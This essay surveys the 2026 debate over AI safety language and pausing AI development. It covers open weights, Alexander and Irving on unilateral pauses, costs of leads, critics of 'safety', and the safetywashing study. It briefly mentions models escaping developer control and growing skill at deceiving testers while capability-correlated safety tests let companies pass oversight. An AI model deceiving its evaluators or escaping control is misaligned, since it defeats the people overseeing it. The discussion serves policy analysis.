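| Close the weights | Hacking and biological attacks | Criminals who download the model | The same model under its developer's supervision | Until someone publishes an equally capable model | The developer |
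| Open the weights | Hidden faults, and a few companies with too much power | The owners of closed models | Those companies alone having the best models | The long run | Whoever downloads the model |

Dropping the word "safety" does little to bring racers and pausers together. They fear much the same harm but compare it with different alternatives. Each comparison makes sense given what its user expects to happen, so this part of the dispute is mostly a factual one about whether rivals would stop if asked or forced to.

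Arguments about publishing model weights change when the word "safe" is replaced with the specific harms each side means. "It is safe to publish this model" and "it is unsafe to publish this model" contradict each other. But publishing a model can both help criminals break into hospital computer systems and keep three companies from controlling a technology everyone needs. Someone who believes it will do both has to choose between two harms. That is a moral decision, but the word "safe" makes it look like a measurement. When both sides are talking about attacks on hospitals, they disagree about facts, such as whether hospital staff could use the model to repair their systems before an attacker used it to break in.

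The last column is the easiest for speakers to leave blank. Amodei, Zuckerberg and Bernie Sanders could all say "we must build AI safely" without explaining who "we" are. Without the word, each has to name someone, and they name different people.

### Alexander and Irving on stopping alone

The same test works on a real argument between Scott Alexander and Geoffrey Irving, who both favour some kind of pause. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, which many people in the AI safety movement read. Irving is chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution and has worked at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute.

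In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) sorts the ways of surviving advanced AI into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, during which people would work on alignment or on making humans more intelligent. Plan C applies if the world fails to agree on a pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would stop together for as long as their joint lead lasted, work on alignment, and release a superintelligence just before less careful rivals caught up. Alexander wants them to wait until the last moment to stop, because AI systems on the brink of superintelligence would be the most useful for alignment research. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can stop the race.

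Alexander calls the view he opposes SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". On this view, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects others to keep racing. Its employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and a country should restrict AI even if others don't. Alexander objects that SURA's supporters have no plan for what happens next, and that they would ruin Plan C for little or no improvement in the odds of Plan A.

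Three days later, Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, one frontier company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It defines the stop to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It offers to improve the definition with anyone who joins, and if nobody does, it resumes training.

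| Question | The view Alexander attacks | Alexander's Plan C | Irving's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops? | Every company that takes alignment seriously | The leading companies, by agreement | One company, before any agreement |
| When? | Now | When their lead is about to run out | Without waiting for others |
| What if rivals carry on? | It stays stopped | They release their system just before the rivals do | It resumes training |
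| What do its staff do? | Quit | Work on alignment | Move to alignment and products |

The first and third columns differ on the last two questions, but the dispute there is largely about what "unilateral pause" means. Alexander took it to mean a stop with no way to restart, while Irving took it to mean a trial. Alexander doesn't think a careful company should stay stopped while careless ones overtake it. Irving agrees, since his company would start again.

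Alexander himself has complained of a similar confusion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a pause that would bind both the United States and China, and an opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead during an American pause. But some people do hold roughly the view Alexander attacked. Soares and others in the movement have long urged companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do, so Irving's word "strawman" is more accurate about the best arguments for stopping alone than about everyone who makes them.

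### Whether rivals would follow

Even with the verbal part of their dispute settled, Alexander and Irving disagree about who should move first. A promise to stop if others stop seems easier to get from a company than a decision to stop alone, since the company gives up nothing until the others act. Irving disputes this because a company that made such a promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which he thinks companies rarely do. His own proposal mostly postpones this problem, because the company would later have to decide whether its rivals had responded well enough for it to stay stopped.

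A rough calculation shows what each side needs to believe. Suppose a company stops for *t* months. Research during that time is worth only a fraction *r* of the same research done later, on better models. If rivals ignore the stop, the company has therefore wasted (1 − *r*) × *t* months of its lead. If they follow, which has probability *q*, everyone gains *G* extra months of useful research. The trial is worth making if

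*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*) × *t*.

Suppose the company stops for six weeks (*t* = 1.5), early research is worth half as much (*r* = 0.5), and a joint pause would add a year (*G* = 12). The trial is worthwhile if the chance that rivals follow is above about 6%. If the company instead stays stopped until it uses up a six-month lead, the chance has to be above 20%. So an objection may rule out an open-ended stop without ruling out a short one, as Irving argues.

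The numbers are invented, and *q* probably depends on *t*. Rivals who expect a company to restart in six weeks can wait. An open-ended stop requires a greater sacrifice from the company but might also put more pressure on its rivals, so Irving's time-limited version may be less likely to work.

There is a little evidence about *q*. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic did not follow. In November Amodei announced something closer to Irving's proposal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and protect its weights. A commenter added that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. But Anthropic did not stop capability research, and Amodei justified the delay by Anthropic's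 own standards and did not tie its length to what rivals did.

The report of a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday is more relevant to countries than to companies. Weinberg (2026), in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, describes the pause it examines. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can run approved models but are of little practical use for training new ones, and most or all of the older chips would gradually go out of service. The group concluded that a pause of at least ten years is feasible if leaders would prefer one, provided they could be confident that others were pausing or that they would soon detect cheating. That weakens the objection that nobody could verify an agreement, but it doesn't show that leaders would want one, which people preparing for Plan C doubt.

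### What a lead is worth

Alexander's plan depends on having a lead to use. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with him on economic grounds. Careful monitoring and delays cost money, so a company can afford them only if it is ahead and has some market power. He argues that if the leaders paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

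Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left when it matters. If so, a six-week trial would last longer than the lead, but Plan C would probably struggle too, since a month is very little time to align a superintelligence. A short lead therefore counts against both plans and in favour of an agreement that includes the rivals.

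They also disagree about when the danger arrives. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. If that is right, a company that stops today would use up its lead studying models too weak to learn much from. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence may well arrive by early 2028 and that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. On that timeline, a company waiting for the last moment to stop could easily miss it. It may be too late to act before anyone knows which forecast is better.

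### The moral dispute that remains

If everyone agreed on the forecasts, some people would still think it wrong to build a system that might kill everyone, even to prevent someone worse from building it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks a person needs a very good reason not to stop. He accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause will probably not happen and the world must prepare for that. He also thinks moderate calls to stop would probably help Plan C as well as Plan A, and that the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look.

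Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disagrees more deeply in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares Plan C with openly nationalist calls for America to win the race. He finds Alexander's tone much wiser, but thinks both plans make the same argument, that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. His objection uses a distinction Alexander drew earlier between methods that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, and methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Every side in a race can believe it is the good one, and accelerating works just as well for those who are mistaken.

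Alexander replied with analogies, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reprints before offering others. Alexander wrote that war is evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not want one to do so while its enemies kept theirs. Pace asks the reader to imagine governing Mexico while drug cartels arm themselves to overthrow the state. A group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

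The two sets of analogies differ in their facts as well as their morals. In Pace's Mexican example, a government can stop both groups, but nobody has that power over Ukraine and Russia. Which example readers find closer to AI will therefore depend on whether they think governments could stop all the AI companies. The examples also treat the careful side's project differently. An army that defends its country doesn't usually endanger the whole world, but a careful company's superintelligence might.

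The moral question is whether a company may impose a 10% chance of disaster on everyone to replace someone else's 30%. A person who judges actions only by their results would say yes, if the figures were right and there were no better option. Others would say that nobody may impose such a risk without the consent of the people who bear it, and no forecast could settle whether they are right.

A smaller group differs from both sides about how bad it would be never to build superintelligence. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) says it would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that investors frightened by a pause might not return. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) finds it hard to believe that people would abandon such a valuable technology forever. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who doesn't want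 the fire put out in case they can never get warm again.

### What the disputants share

Alexander, Irving, Amodei and Lifland disagree about much, but they all expect AI far more powerful than today's to arrive soon. They think the gravest harm would come from those future systems. They also give technical experts and companies the main role in preventing that harm, even when they want governments to intervene.

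Many campaigners against racing also expect people to build superintelligence eventually. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an essay about how to describe the movement's two camps, proposes international coordination to stop the race. Humanity would then get on a better course and build an aligned superintelligence. On that view, pausers and racers both intend for superintelligence to be built and disagree about how to do it.

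Jurkovic ranks persuading companies to slow down without government involvement among the most promising strategies for people without technical training, along with lobbying California. He recommends lobbying the federal government only if there is an incident roughly ten times worse than the attack on Hugging Face. This is a practical judgement, since companies can act faster than Congress, but the public would then depend on the few executives whose conduct is in question. Grace reports that some people around her regard the public as a "wild and crazy god" that would be dangerous to wake, but she disagrees.

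The consensus has exceptions. The 2025 statement on superintelligence made public support a condition for going ahead, and Sanders wants to take the decision away from the companies. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes an argument among many competing voices and ideologies. Several of those voices reject at least one of the three shared assumptions.

### Critics who start from present harm

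In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, answered the Future of Life Institute's letter together with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They wrote that people and companies are already causing harm by exploiting workers, taking data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They also rejected the idea that AI's course is fixed and that society can choose only how fast to follow it. In their view, companies chose to build larger and larger models for profit.

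The best reply to the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate harms is that a society can worry about both. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about the public's attention, but weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money and may drop one subject to take up another.

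Events have also strengthened the expectation that powerful AI is coming. As Vitalik Buterin points out, people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and proving the Riemann hypothesis with AI in 2026. But rapid progress doesn't show that companies had no choice. They could have built these systems more slowly or built something else, and a forecast that they won't isn't evidence that they lack the option.

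The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson kept the word "safety" but objected to its narrow technical meaning. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, they argued that only an approach that studies technology and society together can limit the dangers of advanced AI. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes their warning that people use unchecked technology "to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights". On their account, making AI safe includes protecting those rights.

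Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects that need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also preferred precise terms, so that someone worried about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes. This is a strong reply for research, since a test for biased lending won't show whether a model can escape its developer's control. It is a weaker reply about power, because Lazar and Nelson were asking who sets the agenda, and separate names don't determine which problems governments fund.

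Each side suspects the other of changing what "safety" means. Nelson told Albergotti that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always used the word broadly, and that Britain's new institute was trying to narrow it. Yudkowsky guessed that bias researchers were broadening it to kill efforts to prevent extinction. Mike Solana, a technology investor, thought the "purposeful confusion of terms" helped people who promote diversity. Different communities have used the word in each sense, so each of them can cite past usage that supports the meaning they prefer.

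### The case against the word itself

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, wants critics to resist the word altogether. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, wrote this two weeks after Harris's speech in London. He thought her broad definition was smart politics but would turn every complaint about AI into a request for audits, standards and reports. Someone who objects to constant workplace surveillance might then win regular accuracy checks on the software, but the surveillance would continue.

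He supports this with a history by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and invoked a "right to safety", which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made police violence look legitimate as long as officers followed procedure. Reformers ended up modernising police departments and helped build the system that later filled American prisons.

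Some of what followed fits Chen's prediction. California's SB 53 requires plans and incident reports, and the British institute stopped working on bias. But Sanders and Casar have used the language of safety to call for outlawing a whole class of technology, so the word doesn't limit its users to asking for audits. Chen could correctly answer that a ban on superintelligence would leave today's surveillance and working conditions alone. His comparison is also weak because nobody knows what Truman's reformers would have achieved with different words, and in 1940s America they might have achieved nothing.

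Chen rejects "safety" as a political slogan but accepts it as a property a system should have, and he writes that of course AI should be safe. This position is consistent but hard to maintain in public, because an official can always quote only the part that endorses safety.

### Who may set the pace

Karpf accepts that AI could do serious harm and that competition makes it worse, but he rejects the assumption that companies should design the remedy. His best argument concerns the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside the companies. Karpf has seen junior jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will probably come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron,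 the energy company that collapsed in 2001. As an alternative, he cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold companies liable for harm.

Ramos (2026), in *What Dario Amodei’s recent call for a pause on AI gets wrong*, makes a similar point more gently. She thinks calls for stronger governance are sensible but warns against giving developers too much influence over it.

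The best reply to Karpf's objection is that outsiders need access before they can regulate anything, and the companies currently control that access. An evaluator with no power to punish can still publish something useful. METR's report on how far Anthropic had automated its own research gave Jurkovic his main evidence that superintelligence may be less than two years away, and he used it to argue for a pause. This answers only part of the objection, because METR could not make Anthropic slow down.

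### Those who think the danger is exaggerated

Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, rejects the claim that sufficiently advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Gyges sees AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way physics and biology are, though perhaps more so, and thinks society should manage it similarly. This is a good answer to people who are nearly certain of doom, but Amodei and Alexander aren't, and they still want precautions. Physics and biology also produced nuclear weapons and laboratory pathogens, which governments control much more strictly than AI, so treating AI like those sciences could mean far tighter rules.

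Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, tend to see safety as a pretext for control. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen borrowed a story about Prohibition, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. He argued that some supporters of AI regulation believe in the danger, as the Baptists did, while others are bootleggers, executives who want regulations to protect them from start-ups and open models. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

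A warning can be true even if someone profits from it, and Andreessen himself has money in AI companies that regulation might slow down. We can also check for bootlegging by looking at who bears the cost of the rules. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with large revenues, so most start-ups escape them. Amodei has asked Congress to create a power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. These facts count against the simplest version of the charge, but they don't exclude a subtler one, in which large companies accept rules they can easily afford because the rules make them look trustworthy.

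Vitalik Buterin, who does not want to accelerate, makes a better argument about control. If AI is as important to prosperity as industry was in the nineteenth century, he asks, why should a small group in one country decide who gets first-class access to it? He sympathizes with Chinese and other companies that publish their weights. Alexander would probably answer that somebody will have that power whatever he recommends, and that he would rather it be someone who takes alignment seriously. Neither can show that his preferred holder of the power would use it well. Spreading the power widely avoids having to trust a few people, but it also gives power to people who would misuse it.

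### What opponents gain from a shared word

People with different fears can work together more easily under one name. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that ordinary worries about jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance connect with the movement's fears of losing control of AI. A worker who expects a machine to replace her and a researcher who expects machines to replace human decision-makers both fear that people will become powerless. A movement that welcomed the worker would be larger and harder to dismiss. It would also have to do something about her job, or she would soon see that the campaign served other people's concerns and not hers.

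Shared assumptions can also make arguments more productive. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, began on opposite sides of that question. They exchanged statements in private and revised them until neither wanted further changes, and by then they had convinced each other on many points. Their previous debate used the same method but had not brought their views together like this. People who volunteer for such an exercise are unusually willing to change their minds, and both already wanted to reduce the risk from AI. If one of them had thought the risk imaginary, they would first have had to debate whether it was real.

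A public commitment to safety also gives outsiders a standard for judging AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) points out that the companies' chief executives signed a statement in 2023 that AI poses a risk of extinction, and that Amodei once said in a podcast, "I think we shouldn't be racing ahead". The post argues that the companies have since done almost nothing to slow down, and concludes that people should ignore whatever the companies say about risk.

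The criticism depends on those statements, since nobody can accuse a company of hypocrisy if it never stated a principle. But the conclusion is too strong. OpenAI had already paused some of its training when the post appeared on September 28, 2026. And if outsiders followed the advice to ignore what companies say about risk, they would lose the standard used in the post to judge those companies.

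The shared vocabulary probably also made the 2026 reversal easier to explain. In September Amodei could ask for a slowdown and present it as a new way to reach Anthropic's old goal. An executive who had always justified speed by citing profit would have had to admit that the goal had changed, and investors might have objected. The same flexibility allows a company to reverse again. If a rival pulled ahead next year, Amodei could just as naturally cite safety as his reason to speed up.

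### Safetywashing

The most serious drawback is safetywashing, in which a company appears to meet the standard by passing off capabilities work as safety work. For example, a company might call its new model's more truthful answers a safety achievement when the model is simply larger and knows more.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues combined many models' results on tests of general ability into a single capability score for each model. They then checked how closely results on popular safety tests followed that score. Results on many of the safety tests followed it closely, so a developer could improve its safety results just by training a more capable model. Ren and colleagues proposed that safety research should aim at goals that are measurably separate from general progress.

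Suppose that models with a capability score of 60 usually score 70 on a test of truthfulness, and models with a capability score of 80 usually score 78. A developer's older model scored 60 for capability and 70 for truthfulness, and its new model scores 80 and 78. The eight-point gain in truthfulness is what we would expect from the extra capability, so the developer's safety team deserves no special credit for it. If the team had raised the older model's truthfulness score to 78 while its capability stayed at 60, they would deserve credit for the whole improvement.

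*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, and points out that alignment research was poor before GPT-3 in 2020 because researchers had no general system to study. The argument has some merit. Alignment techniques made language models far more useful, and a model that makes fewer medical mistakes harms fewer patients, whatever the reason for the improvement. A capability gain can therefore be a real safety gain. Ren and colleagues' test is consistent with this, since it only checks whether the gain would have arrived anyway.

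The answer matters for pacing because Amodei would let the government block models whose capabilities rise without matching improvements in safety. If officials measured safety with tests whose scores rise automatically with capability, every more capable model would show a matching improvement. A company could then race as fast as it liked and pass each time, while dangers such as skill at hacking or deceiving testers kept growing.
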